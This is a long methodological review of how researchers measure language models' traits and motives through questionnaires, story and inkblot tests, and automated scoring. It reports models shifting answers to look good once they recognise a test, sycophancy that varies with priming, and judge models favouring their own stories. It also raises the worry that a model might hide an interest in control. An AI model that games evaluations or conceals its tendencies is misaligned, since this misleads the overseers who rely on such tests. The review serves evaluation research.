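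Priming is a particular risk with language models because they produce text by continuing the text already in the conversation. When a model gets its first dilemma in the same conversation as the questionnaire, that text already contains 13 statements about independent judgement and the model's own ratings of them. This makes the model more likely to ignore the user's suggestion, even without an instruction to be consistent. Similarly, if Marta rated 13 statements about letting colleagues finish their sentences just before a meeting, she might interrupt less than usual, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire had measured her usual behaviour.

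Moving the task to a new conversation separates these explanations. A shared cause remains because the model is the same, but the questionnaire is no longer in the conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. The models almost never switched to the user's answer after a questionnaire about independent judgement, but they switched on 43% of the dilemmas after one about deferring and on 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. Their self-descriptions stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the next, with a correlation of .59, but their behaviour changed.

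Even questionnaires that never mention the behaviour can change it. After the Big Five questionnaire, the models switched to the user's answer only 17% of the time. They also took more risks in the card game, turning over 13.2 cards per round on average instead of 8.9. A developer who gave a model a personality questionnaire just before a sycophancy test would greatly underestimate how sycophantic the model will be with users.

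Priming may come from the questions, the model's answers or both. To find out which, researchers could leave the statements in the conversation but replace the model's ratings with different ones. If the model then followed the false ratings, its answers would be causing the priming. If it behaved as before, the wording of the questions would be enough to cause it. Kocielnik and colleagues did not run this test, and their results fit either explanation.

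### What remains in a new conversation

Honesty is the best case for specific questions, since most of its correlation remained when the behaviour was tested in a new conversation. There was no questionnaire in that conversation to prime the behaviour, so a shared cause is the natural explanation. The correlation averaged .53 but varied widely between models. It was between .86 and .97 in three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B) and .15 or lower in seven others. Specific questions about confidence seem to have worked very well for a few models and hardly at all for most.

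Even among those three, the honesty result is open to some doubt. Keeping confidence stable is not the opposite of calibrating it, since a well-calibrated model may have no reason to change its confidence. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore could not apply the check they used elsewhere to rule out a model's general rating habits as the explanation, and they call the result provisional.

Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between conversations, at .65 and .66. Qwen3 235B fell from .72 to −.14, despite its excellent result on honesty. A developer could not have predicted this from a model's questionnaire answers in the first conversation. Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable, but no model that had lost the link between ratings and behaviour regained it, and the correlation for honesty fell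 to .38.

### Why the bias result is upside down

Taken at face value, the table's negative correlation for implicit bias means that the stronger a model's reported intention to sort words without bias, the more it sorts them by stereotype. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with findings in people, whose stated attitudes correlate only weakly with their scores on implicit tests, and sometimes negatively when they are trying hard to suppress a bias. They suggest that safety training has changed models' self-reports about bias more than the underlying associations.

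The way they scored behaviour suggests a simpler explanation. Imagine a model that always sorts words with a bias of .8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first questionnaire, it rates its intention to sort without bias at 7. On the second, it rates its intention to sort quickly and intuitively at 3. Its behaviour after the first questionnaire scores .2, because biased sorting goes against the policy named there. The same behaviour scores .8 after the second. The higher rating is paired with the lower score, so the correlation is −1 even though the model's behaviour never changed.

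The data fit this account well. The models' bias scores hardly depended on whether the conversation included a questionnaire, and scores from the two kinds of conversation correlated at .98. When the researchers compared matched pairs of runs using the raw amount of bias, the correlation was only .16, with no sign of the strong inversion. The size of the inversion in each model may therefore depend mainly on how much more firmly the model endorses unbiased sorting than intuitive sorting. The inversion was almost perfect in the two Claude models and absent in Qwen3 235B.

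The models endorse one policy and follow the other, the same gap that Bai and colleagues had already found between GPT-4's stated views and how it sorts words. We can explain this without supposing that good intentions make a model more biased, or that it is struggling to suppress anything. The resemblance to the two kinds of human motive is also loose, because neither the ratings nor the word lists were tested as predictors of further behaviour.

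### When it is worth asking

The evidence supports a narrower version of this view than its defenders first held. A model's answers to specific questions sometimes help predict what it will do in another conversation, but this depends on the model and the behaviour. A developer can find out which cases are reliable only by also measuring the behaviour in a separate conversation.

Asking a model about something like sycophancy saves little work, because the behaviour itself is so easy to sample. Self-report would be most valuable for behaviour that is dangerous or expensive to test, such as what a model would do with control of a company's accounts, but its accuracy is also hardest to check there. One way around this is to train a known tendency into a model and then ask about it, so that researchers know the right answer without waiting for the model to act.

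Specific questions also require someone to know in advance what to ask. A company might ask a model whether it intends to stay within its budget, report its spending and get approval for large purchases. If the model tends to take over decisions that belong to other departments, it could answer all three questions accurately and the company would still learn nothing about that tendency.

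## The view that stories show what a model's self-report leaves out

A story prompt might reveal a model's tendency to take over other departments' decisions even if nobody had thought to ask about it, because the model could write a story about that when shown a picture of two colleagues at a desk.

Free text also gives a model more room to vary. A rating scale offers five or seven answers, and post-training may have made one of them overwhelmingly likely. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component, a weighted sum of the scores, accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, even though the questionnaires tested very different things. This component seems to reflect how readily a model agrees with statements that presuppose an inner life. A story avoids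 this difficulty because a model can write that Ruth wanted the best launch in the firm's history without claiming to want anything itself.

A story also has no obviously right answer. An assistant is expected to disagree with "I like to be in charge", but Ruth's meeting has no expected outcome. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reworded questionnaire statements to make it less obvious which value or trait each one measured, and the models' answers became less consistent. Part of the consistency that makes questionnaires look reliable may therefore come from models recognising which value or trait a statement measures.

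Finally, supporters point out that people use chatbots to produce text, and hardly ever to fill in rating scales. Song and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with text generation in eight open models. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five ready-made responses that earlier research with 681 people had linked to particular values and traits. They scored each value by the average log-probability the model assigned to the responses linked to it, so a model scored high on benevolence if it was relatively likely to produce benevolent replies.

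Two values questionnaires ranked a model's ten values in much the same order, with an average correlation of .74, but a ranking based on the model's responses correlated with the questionnaires at only about .3. For the Big Five traits, the questionnaires correlated with each other at .77 and with the responses at .26 or .11. People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, helped predict which of the responses they identified with.

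In all eight models, power ranked higher in the responses than in the longer values questionnaire. One would expect this if training had taught the models to deny an interest in power without removing that interest. But if power was already near the bottom of the questionnaire ranking, it had little room to rank any lower in the responses.

These results support the criticism of questionnaires more than the use of stories. Song and colleagues used fixed responses because they consider labelling a model's open-ended answers too prone to error. Stories are also open-ended, so anyone who prefers them has to show that the scoring can be trusted.

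### Scoring a thousand stories

A trained scorer needs 20 to 30 minutes to score one person's set of four to eight stories, according to *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, and research usually requires two scorers. At that rate, each scorer would need about 70 hours to score a thousand stories from one language model.

Counting words is a faster way to analyze stories. In *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), models with assigned personalities each wrote an 800-word personal story, and software sorted the words into 62 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotions. But a word list would probably miss that "kept talking until he gave way" is about power, because none of the individual words is.

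Nilsson, Runge and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans’*, instead trained one language model for each motive, using 85,028 sentences that human scorers had marked. Each model estimates the probability that an expert would mark a sentence for that motive, and the software adds up these probabilities and corrects for length. For example, three sentences with probabilities of .9, .4 and .1 for power would count as 1.4 marks before the correction.

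For people whose stories the models had not seen, the models' agreement with the human scores was .85 for achievement, .87 for power and .89 for affiliation. These are intraclass correlations, which resemble ordinary correlations but also fall if one scorer consistently scores higher than the other. The paper's supplement, *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*, gives average agreement between human scorers in earlier research as .81, .75 and .82 for the same motives. The comparison slightly favors the models, because they had learned from stories in the same scored collection that Nilsson and colleagues used to test them, while the human figures come from several unrelated studies.

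Agreement on single sentences was lower, between .65 and .74, but many of the errors cancel out over a whole set of stories. The human scorers may also have made some of the errors. When Nilsson and colleagues had three new scorers look at sentences on which the models and the original scorers strongly disagreed, the new scorers sided with the models 85% of the time. The models also reproduced the results of two classic experiments in which researchers had aroused a motive in people before they wrote.

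The models did less well on the 1,358 sentences in Winter's training material. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026) reports that their marks correlated with the official ones at .60 for achievement, .65 for power and .71 for affiliation. The models marked 230 sentences for power, 147 of them correctly, and missed another 42. A rival system reached correlations of .77 to .86, though the comparison comes from one of its developers. In one sentence, a character laughs with a friend about the time the friend pushed her through the ice while they were skating. The manual counts this as both affiliation and power, as did the rival system, but Nilsson and colleagues' models marked it for neither.

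Accuracy also depends on the picture. In an earlier version of the models, agreement on achievement was .86 for stories about a scene of applause but only .19 for stories about a couple by a river, presumably because few people write about achievement in response to that picture. A researcher who shows a language model only two or three pictures can't assume that the average figure applies to them.

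Fiction written by language models differs even more from the text these systems learned to score. People taking the Picture Story Exercise write quickly and mostly plainly, while chatbots tend to write polished prose with many metaphors. *Motivational Computing* (2026) reports that the rival system has trouble with metaphors and idioms, even though it was trained on more than 350,000 sentences. The paper recommends checking scores by hand for kinds of text that were not in the training data. In a study of models, experts would need to score a sample of the models' own stories before the software could be trusted with the rest.

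### Arousing a motive in a model

Perfect agreement with experts would still show only that the software applies Winter's rules correctly. Those rules are based on arousal experiments with people, and nobody has shown that the same content distinguishes one state of a model from another.

A model learns from human writing, so content that appears together in human stories will probably appear together in the model's stories. This is a reason to expect coherent scores, but a model could produce them just by imitating how ambitious people write. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* explains that McClelland took a story to express the writer's current state, which depends on both a lasting motive and the situation. A model starting a new conversation has no hunger or memory of a failed exam, so its situation consists of the prompt.

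Researchers could still repeat the arousal method. In the simplest version, the model would read a charismatic speech in half of the runs and a travel report in the other half, then write about the same pictures. But the speech might only prime the model, making words about power more likely without changing anything resembling a motive. McClelland and Atkinson avoided this problem in their hunger study because their participants had missed a few meals rather than read an essay about food.

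A better experiment would avoid words about power. The model could play a game with a partner using only numbered moves, choosing the partner's moves in half of the runs and having its own moves chosen by the partner in the other half. Suppose that characters give orders in 30% of the stories the model writes after choosing its partner's moves and in 12% of those it writes after the partner chooses its moves, but offer help equally often in both. For this model, giving orders would then count as power content and offering help would not, regardless of how Winter's manual scores them in stories written by people.

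The experiment would also need evidence outside the stories that the model's state had changed. If the model took over more of a shared task after the version that produced more orders, the new scoring rule would have some of the support that Winter's rules have in people. If only the stories changed, the model might just have taken a plot from the game.

Researchers can also choose categories that suit models from the start. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) coded models' open narratives for 11 motifs, including replaceability, pressure from evaluation and the idea that one's worth depends on being useful. The coding was blind to experimental condition and required a quoted passage for every mark. These motifs fit how chatbots write about themselves better than achievement or affiliation do. But they need the same kind of evidence, since a model that has read a lot of science fiction can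 write about being replaced without any tendency to resist it.

### Fifteen models and seven pictures

In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the original TAT pictures to 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model wrote nine stories per picture, three for each of three wordings of the instructions, and each in a new conversation. There were 63 stories per model and 945 in all.

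They scored the stories with the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale – Global (SCORS-G) rather than for motives. In this clinical system, a rater reads the whole story and scores it from 1 to 7 on each of eight scales. High scores indicate a more mature understanding of oneself and other people.

| Scales | What they rate | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Social causality; complexity of representations; identity and coherence of self | Whether the story explains why people act as they do, gives them depth, and portrays a coherent self | 6.23 to 6.36 |
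| Affective quality; investment in relationships | Emotional tone, and how much the relationships matter | About 5.96 to 5.98 |
| Investment in moral standards; self-esteem; management of aggression | Commitment to values, sense of worth, and how characters handle anger | 4.92 to 5.54 |

To find suitable scoring models, Dzega and colleagues had candidates rate 90 example stories from the SCORS-G guidelines, which trained experts had already rated. They chose two Claude models (3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet) and two GPT models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). These models' rankings of the stories correlated with the experts' at .60 to .68, and their ratings differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average. Each of the four then rated every new story three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

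Dzega and colleagues call the scoring models' ability excellent, which is generous, because a correlation of .68 means that the two rankings share less than half of their variation. Averaging over 63 stories removes most of the random error, but not a tendency to rate one scale too low.

The check was also weaker for aggression, where the results were most interesting. The guidelines contain 92 stories, but the researchers left out two that some candidates had refused to rate. Both involved physical intimacy and potential violence, so they were probably among the more useful stories for testing ratings of aggression.

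Scores varied with the picture. They were lowest for a silhouette against a bright window (5.47 on average) and a figure huddled on the floor with a gun nearby (5.67), and people also score lower on these two. The wording of the instructions mattered much less. It had a statistically significant effect on two of the eight scales (p = .016 and .034), and neither effect would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight scales.

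### Is a low aggression score a failure?

Dzega and colleagues conclude that the models understand interpersonal dynamics very well but consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression. They suggest that training to avoid hostile output may have led the models to leave conflict out of their stories, but acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish this from an inability to portray conflict.

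The averages may simply reflect a lack of conflict in some of the stories. If nobody in a story gets angry, the rater has no anger to assess and would presumably give a score near the middle of the scale. Suppose half of a model's stories have no conflict and score 4, and the other half handle conflict well and score 6. The average is 5, close to what the models got, even though this hypothetical model never handled aggression badly. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report separately on the stories that contain conflict. They did not analyse the content of the stories, which they list as a limitation.

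The same applies to moral standards and self-esteem, since many good stories don't involve a moral struggle or a character's opinion of himself. But nearly every story explains why people do things, so the social causality scale rarely lacks material.

### Writing skill

Newer and larger models generally scored higher within each family, though less consistently than Dzega and colleagues describe. GPT-5 had the highest average over all eight scales, at 6.7, and the oldest Llama model had the lowest, at 5.1. But GPT-4o mini (5.9) scored above the newer GPT-4.1 (5.8), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (6.2) above its successor, Claude Sonnet 4 (6.0), and Llama 4 Scout (5.5) above the larger Llama 4 Maverick (5.2).

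Newer models also write better, and good writing raises scores on several of the scales. A story with layered characters and clear motives will score well on complexity and social causality, whatever the writer's own dispositions. In people, scores on these two scales rise with intelligence test scores. The simplest interpretation of GPT-5's result is that the model is very good at writing the kind of story that scores well.

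One could test this by having GPT-5 rewrite the Llama models' stories without changing what happens in them. If the scores rose by a full point, prose would account for most of the difference between the models. Having GPT-5 write its own plots in the style of a hurried student would be equally informative.

This problem should affect motive scores from Winter's manual less, because "He told her to leave" counts as power even in a badly written story. But a skilled writer might include more of everything the manual counts, so researchers would have to correct for richness of content as well as length.

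Dzega and colleagues gave the models no questionnaire and measured no behaviour outside the stories, so their results can't establish that stories reveal something self-report leaves out. To test this, they could have asked the same 15 models how they deal with anger and then observed how each responds to an abusive user. If the aggression scores had predicted the responses better than the self-descriptions did, that would have justified some of the trust supporters place in the test.

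### Scoring models that also wrote the stories

All four scoring models were among the 15 that wrote the stories, so GPT-5, for example, helped to grade its own stories and may have favoured them. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the answers' quality explained. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral models did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models on tasks with images and found some self-preference in all of them, though relatively little in GPT-4o and more in Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence of family preference even when judges follow a rubric.

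The size and direction of the bias vary widely. *UDA* (2025) reports that some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. The bias was much smaller in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where models judged feedback on stories. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma model chose its own family's feedback 3.8 percentage points more often, a Llama model 2.6 points more often, and a Qwen model 2.8 points less often.

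Favouritism is unlikely to explain the large differences between models, such as GPT-5's 0.8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 5.9. Two of the four scoring models were GPT models, but to produce the whole gap, each would have had to add 1.6 points to GPT-5's stories, a very large amount on a seven-point scale. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored no higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both were grading themselves. Favouritism could easily change the order of models that are a tenth of a point apart, however.

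Both families rated every story, so the researchers could use the existing ratings to check whether the GPT models rate GPT stories higher than the Claude models do, relative to how the two families rate the other stories.

This would not detect a taste that all four scoring models share. Contreras found signs that language models agree with one another about what makes a good assistant more than they agree with people, and the same may be true of what makes a good story. The human ratings in the guidelines can't show whether it is, because they are for stories that people told. Experts would have to rate some of the models' stories too.

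### Smaller studies with pictures and inkblots

The earlier *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) used more pictures but only two models. It gave 30 TAT pictures to GPT-4o and QvQ 72B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one of GPT-4o's stories, two sisters find their father's hidden journal and sneak down to a cove to find out what he is doing. Most scores for both models were between 3 and 5, and GPT-4o's varied more.

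Kundu and Goswami also used SCORS-G, simplified to levels from 1 to 5, although they report a score of 6 for one story. In their version, a story gets a 1 for aggression if it clearly contains an aggressive event or central conflict, and a higher score if the conflict is less important. Dzega and colleagues describe almost the reverse, with high scores requiring a story to acknowledge hostile content. A story that avoids conflict could therefore score well in Kundu and Goswami's study but only moderately in the other.

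GPT-4o scored 1 for aggression on a picture that shows a rifle and a surgical operation. That may only reflect the rifle in the picture. With one story per picture and no comparison with human raters, it is hard to tell a disposition from a sensible response to the picture.

Others have used inkblots. *GenPT* (2026) combines them with the TAT, while Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, used them alone, showing each of the ten Rorschach cards once to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Human movement appeared in 7 of GPT-4o's 15 responses and 1 of Gemini's 20. Clinicians associate such responses with empathy, but Csigó and Cserey warn against treating the results as evidence of an inner world.

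The comparison between models was also uneven. GPT-4o responded to the standard question, "What might it be?", while the other two needed an instruction to respond as a human test-taker. Grok then mentioned art projects it said it had done at school. Each model had only one session, so we can't tell whether any of these differences would recur.

Csigó and Cserey asked Claude 3.7 to count and interpret the responses as well. It miscounted GPT-4o's responses and missed some of the human themes. It also described the models as harmonious and well regulated, but the researchers thought a clinician who believed a person had given the same answers might suspect paranoia or narcissism. The raters in Dzega and colleagues' study at least had to match experts on known examples before scoring new ones.

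### Values extracted from free answers

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, made the comparison that the picture studies lack. They measured the values of 17 models with both questionnaires and free text, and checked which results better predicted a separate measure of safety. The free text consisted of answers to questions rather than stories, so the study tests only the broader claim about free responses.

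Their method first uses a language model to break a text into short statements of opinion, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, trained for this purpose, decides whether each statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, the statement's score is:

score = probability that it supports the value − probability that it opposes the value

A statement with an 80% chance of supporting universalism and a 10% chance of opposing it scores 0.7. The model's score for that value is the average across all relevant statements. On 200 test statements, the second model classified relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time.

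Some values should conflict. In Schwartz's theory, for example, someone who cares a lot about power tends to care less about benevolence. The questionnaires produced almost entirely positive correlations between values across the 17 models, which suggests that some models give high ratings to everything. The scores from free text followed the theory more closely. Ye and colleagues also looked at four pairs of similar values from different theories, such as individualism and self-direction. The paired values correlated at .57 on average in free text and at .21 in questionnaires.

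The scoring model may have created some of the pattern that seems to favour free text. It had learned from psychological questionnaires which statements support which values. If it counts every remark in favour of ambition as a remark against benevolence, power and benevolence will conflict in its scores no matter what the tested models wrote. Ye and colleagues themselves suggest that such learned relationships helped make the free-text results more coherent.

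The safety predictions are harder to attribute to the scoring model. Ye and colleagues used the value scores to predict which models would do better on a safety benchmark, a collection of harmful requests and similar tests. Predictions from free text were right 85.6% of the time, while those from questionnaires were right 56.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The results varied considerably with how the researchers divided the 17 models into training and testing groups, but the gap is large.

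However, the free text in this comparison came from the models' answers to 100 prompts drawn from the safety benchmark's own data. A model's refusal to help with a crime reveals something about its values, but it also shows directly how the model responds to such requests, which gave the free text an advantage over the questionnaires. A fairer test would extract the models' values from ordinary conversations about work or family and check whether those values predict what the models do when someone asks for something dangerous.

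## Whether story tests resist the pull to look good

Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Supporters of story tests expect stories to suffer from it less than questionnaires do, because the writer can't easily tell what the scorer is looking for. Someone applying for a manager's job can see which answer to "I like to be in charge" will help, but would find it much harder to guess that a scorer will count an unrequested offer of help in a story as power. There is good evidence that the bias affects language models' questionnaire answers, but much weaker evidence that their stories escape it.

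### What models know about questionnaires

The most popular questionnaires are online, along with their scoring keys and many papers about the results, so the internet text used to train models probably includes them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured 21 models' knowledge of four questionnaires on the Big Five traits, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

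| Task for the model | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out a statement, given its number (similarity to the original) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Fill in a statement's missing key word | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Name the trait or value that a statement measures (1 is perfect) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing among five traits |
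| Give the points that each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Answer so as to get a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Most models could not recite the questionnaires. Their attempts to write out a statement resembled the original about as closely as a definition of the trait did. But they could nearly always identify what a statement measured, and the best models could produce a target score almost exactly.

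The researchers call this contamination, meaning that the models saw the tests during training. But a model doesn't need to remember a questionnaire to know that a statement about being talkative measures extraversion, any more than a person does. Writing new statements would solve the problem only if models relied on memory, because a model that understands what the statements are about could tell what new ones measure just as easily.

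### Answers that drift as the purpose becomes clear

Those models aimed for particular scores because the researchers told them to. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* that models also shift their answers without being told to. They gave models a Big Five questionnaire of 100 statements in batches of different sizes, each in a new conversation. A model can hardly tell from one statement that it is taking a personality test, but 20 make it obvious.

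When GPT-4 received 20 statements at a time instead of one, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the direction people prefer, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. A shift that large would put an average person above about 88% of the population. With batches of ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

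Further checks suggest that the models were responding to signs that they were being tested. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted less, did so 45% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single statement came from a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five statements together. Paraphrasing the statements made little difference, which again suggests that the models understood them rather than remembered them.

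A tendency to agree with everything could also raise scores on desirable traits. To test this, Salecha and colleagues reworded the statements so that agreeing always lowered the score for the trait. GPT-4's shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when agreeing always raised the score. If the effects of agreement and social desirability add up, averaging the two results cancels out agreement and leaves about 0.85 standard deviations for social desirability. A tendency to agree would then explain only part of the shift.

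The pull to look good may still not fully explain the rest. GPT-4's answers to single statements were mostly near the middle of the scale, as they might be if it treated AI systems as having no personality to report. A batch of 20 statements might lead it to answer as a typical person would, and people generally describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell a model that an employer wants someone disagreeable. Its agreeableness score should then fall if it is trying to make a good impression, but not if it is imitating a typical person.

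The bias is easy to miss because it doesn't make a questionnaire unreliable. GPT-4's alphas stayed above .80 for each trait, since a model that consistently makes itself look good gives consistent answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites Salecha and colleagues' work as a sign that these questionnaires partly measure social desirability in models instead of stable traits. But it notes that researchers disagree, and that there is support for treating personality questionnaires as valid and reliable for models.

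Some human questionnaires include a scale meant to catch self-flattering answers. It asks about common faults, such as breaking a promise, and someone who denies every one is probably not being candid. Such a scale is hard to apply to a model, because a model that has never made a promise outside a conversation may deny breaking one without any wish to look good.

### What it takes to fake a story

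Faking a questionnaire requires knowing which trait a statement measures and which end of the scale looks better. Faking a story also requires knowing what a scorer counts. Suppose Marta applies for a manager's job and the employer asks her for a story about two people at a desk. She might write about a character who wants a bigger salary and a corner office, without knowing that Winter's manual does not count the wish for money as achievement. If she read the manual, she could do much better by adding a character who persuades, controls or impresses everyone else.

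Hiding a motive takes less knowledge than faking one. Marta could get a low power score by writing about two colleagues who check a delivery list and go home, even if she had never heard of the manual. AI developers worry more that a model will hide an interest in control than that it will fake one.

A shift in a story can reflect a real change in motive rather than faking. If Marta writes more about achievement in a job interview, the interview may have aroused her need to achieve, and a good story test should detect that. This makes resistance to faking harder to define.

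Models can also avoid unflattering content without recognising a test. If training against hostile output explains the low aggression scores that Dzega and colleagues found, the same training would also affect a bedtime story that a parent asked for. Disguising the test would then make no difference.

### A direct comparison of the two methods

*GenPT* (Generative Projective Testing, 2026), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, applies the same attempt at distortion to both kinds of test. To avoid material that models might have seen in training, the researchers made new pictures and inkblots with image generators and wrote new sentence stems, such as "I feel that my father is always ...". In each session, a model wrote stories about 8 pictures, described 10 inkblots and completed 20 sentences.

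The model did all this while playing a character. The personality tests used 15 anime characters whose traits had been rated by users of an online personality database. The mental health tests used 15 profiles of people seeking counselling, each with a level from 0 to 3 for depression and another for suicidal thoughts. Three small language models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Intern-S1-mini) each scored the responses and then used the scores to estimate the character's traits or risk levels. The model also filled in standard questionnaires in character.

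Each character took the tests under neutral instructions and under two framings. One described a job interview and encouraged the character to "show your best self". The other described a confidential counselling room and asked for honest answers. The researchers used two measures to compare the results under each framing with the neutral results.

The first is Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

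kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If observed agreement is .80 and chance agreement is .60, kappa is .20 / .40, or .5. The version used here gives partial credit for near misses, so on a four-level scale, a label that changes by one level counts as two-thirds agreement.

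The second measure looks only at the labels or answers that changed, and asks whether they moved the same way:

direction = larger of (number of rises, number of falls) / (rises + falls)

If seven of ten changed labels fell and three rose, direction is .70. It ranges from .50 to 1, where 1 means that every change went the same way. The researchers wanted a test with high agreement and a direction near .50. The table gives the results for the two mental-health risks, with the scoring model for the free responses in brackets.

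| Test | Job interview: agreement | Job interview: direction | Counselling: agreement | Counselling: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, questionnaire | .67 | .71 | .79 | .88 |
| Suicidal thoughts, free responses (Qwen3) | −.11 | .56 | .05 | .60 |
| Suicidal thoughts, free responses (Phi-4) | .01 | .50 | −.07 | .60 |
| Suicidal thoughts, free responses (Intern-S1) | −.42 | .55 | −.05 | .78 |
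| Depression, questionnaire | .77 | .52 | .76 | .51 |
| Depression, free responses (Qwen3) | −.17 | .55 | −.08 | .50 |
| Depression, free responses (Phi-4) | −.07 | .62 | −.20 | .60 |
| Depression, free responses (Intern-S1) | −.20 | .82 | −.15 | .57 |

Most of the changed questionnaire answers about suicidal thoughts moved towards better health under both framings, but most free-response scores showed no such tendency. Wang and colleagues conclude that free responses resist social-desirability bias best where the stakes are highest.

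On the questionnaire, the answers moved towards health even more consistently under the counselling framing than in the job interview, although the counselling framing asked for honesty and tends to bring out more distress in people. A wish to impress an employer can't explain the counselling result. Perhaps the mention of counselling made the model more careful about expressing suicidal thoughts, even on behalf of a character. The researchers also don't report how many answers changed. A direction of .88 would be strong evidence if 35 of 40 changed answers had moved the same way, but much weaker evidence if 7 of 8 had.

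### Would a random score do as well?

A test that assigned risk levels at random would also show no bias. Its labels under the job-interview framing would match the neutral labels only by chance, so kappa would be close to 0, and the changes would go in both directions.

The free-response results for the two risks look very much like this. Their agreement runs from −.42 to .05, and ten of the twelve figures are below zero. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the small sample, since each character has only one label per risk. But a small sample makes kappa less precise without pushing it towards zero. If the true agreement were .60, the twelve figures should scatter around .60. Kappa can also be low when a test gives almost everyone the same label, but such a test would not be much use for telling characters apart.

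The direction figures are also consistent with random labels. The measure always counts the larger group of changes, so random changes alone give an average above .50, especially when few labels change. If ten labels change at random, the measure averages .62. The twelve free-response figures in the table average .60.

The one large lean in the job-interview results for free responses is also weak evidence. Intern-S1's figure of .82 for depression means that 9 of 11 changed labels moved the same way, towards better health. That is a larger lean than the questionnaire showed for suicidal thoughts under the same framing. But chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in fifteen, and the table contains twelve such figures.

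Wang and colleagues count a result as faking only if it shows both a clear direction and high agreement with the neutral labels, so they do not count Intern-S1's. That rule makes sense for a stable test, where most answers stay the same and the rest move in a flattering direction. But a test with agreement near zero cannot meet it, however much its labels move towards health.

Giving the free-response test twice under neutral instructions would have helped to settle this. If the two neutral sessions had agreed at .70, and a neutral session and the job-interview session had also agreed at about .70, the test would have been stable and the framing would have had little effect on it. If the neutral sessions had also agreed at only −.10, the test would have produced no stable scores for the framing to distort.

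The Big Five results are better evidence for the claim. With Qwen3 as the scoring model, agreement with the neutral labels was .63 for the job interview and .58 for counselling, and the direction scores were .52 and .50. The questionnaire was more stable, at .84 and .85, but leaned slightly one way, at .60 and .61. Random labels would not produce agreement of .63, so here the free-response test measured something and showed little lean. With the other two scoring models, agreement was only .23 to .44.

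The direction measure could hide a bias toward flattering changes. The researchers say that personality traits have no single desirable direction, but Salecha and colleagues found that models raise their scores on four of the Big Five traits and lower them on neuroticism. If a character changed equally often on all five traits and every change was flattering, four-fifths of the changes would be rises and one-fifth would be falls, so direction would be only .80. Scoring each change by whether it made the character look better would have avoided the problem.

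### Accuracy and a change in mood

The researchers also checked each test against the characters' assigned labels. With 15 characters, small counts lie behind the percentages.

| Measure | Questionnaire | Free responses: Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression level correct | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Suicide-risk level correct | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
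| Big Five levels correct | 37% | 33% | 24% | 29% |
| Errors per four-letter personality type | 0.73 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.67 |

In the best suicide-risk result, the free-response test was 40% accurate and the questionnaire 20%, a difference of three characters. Even if Qwen3 got every character right that the questionnaire did, plus three more, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Across all three scoring models and both risks, the free-response test was right in 26 of 90 cases (29%), while random guessing among four levels would be right 25% of the time.

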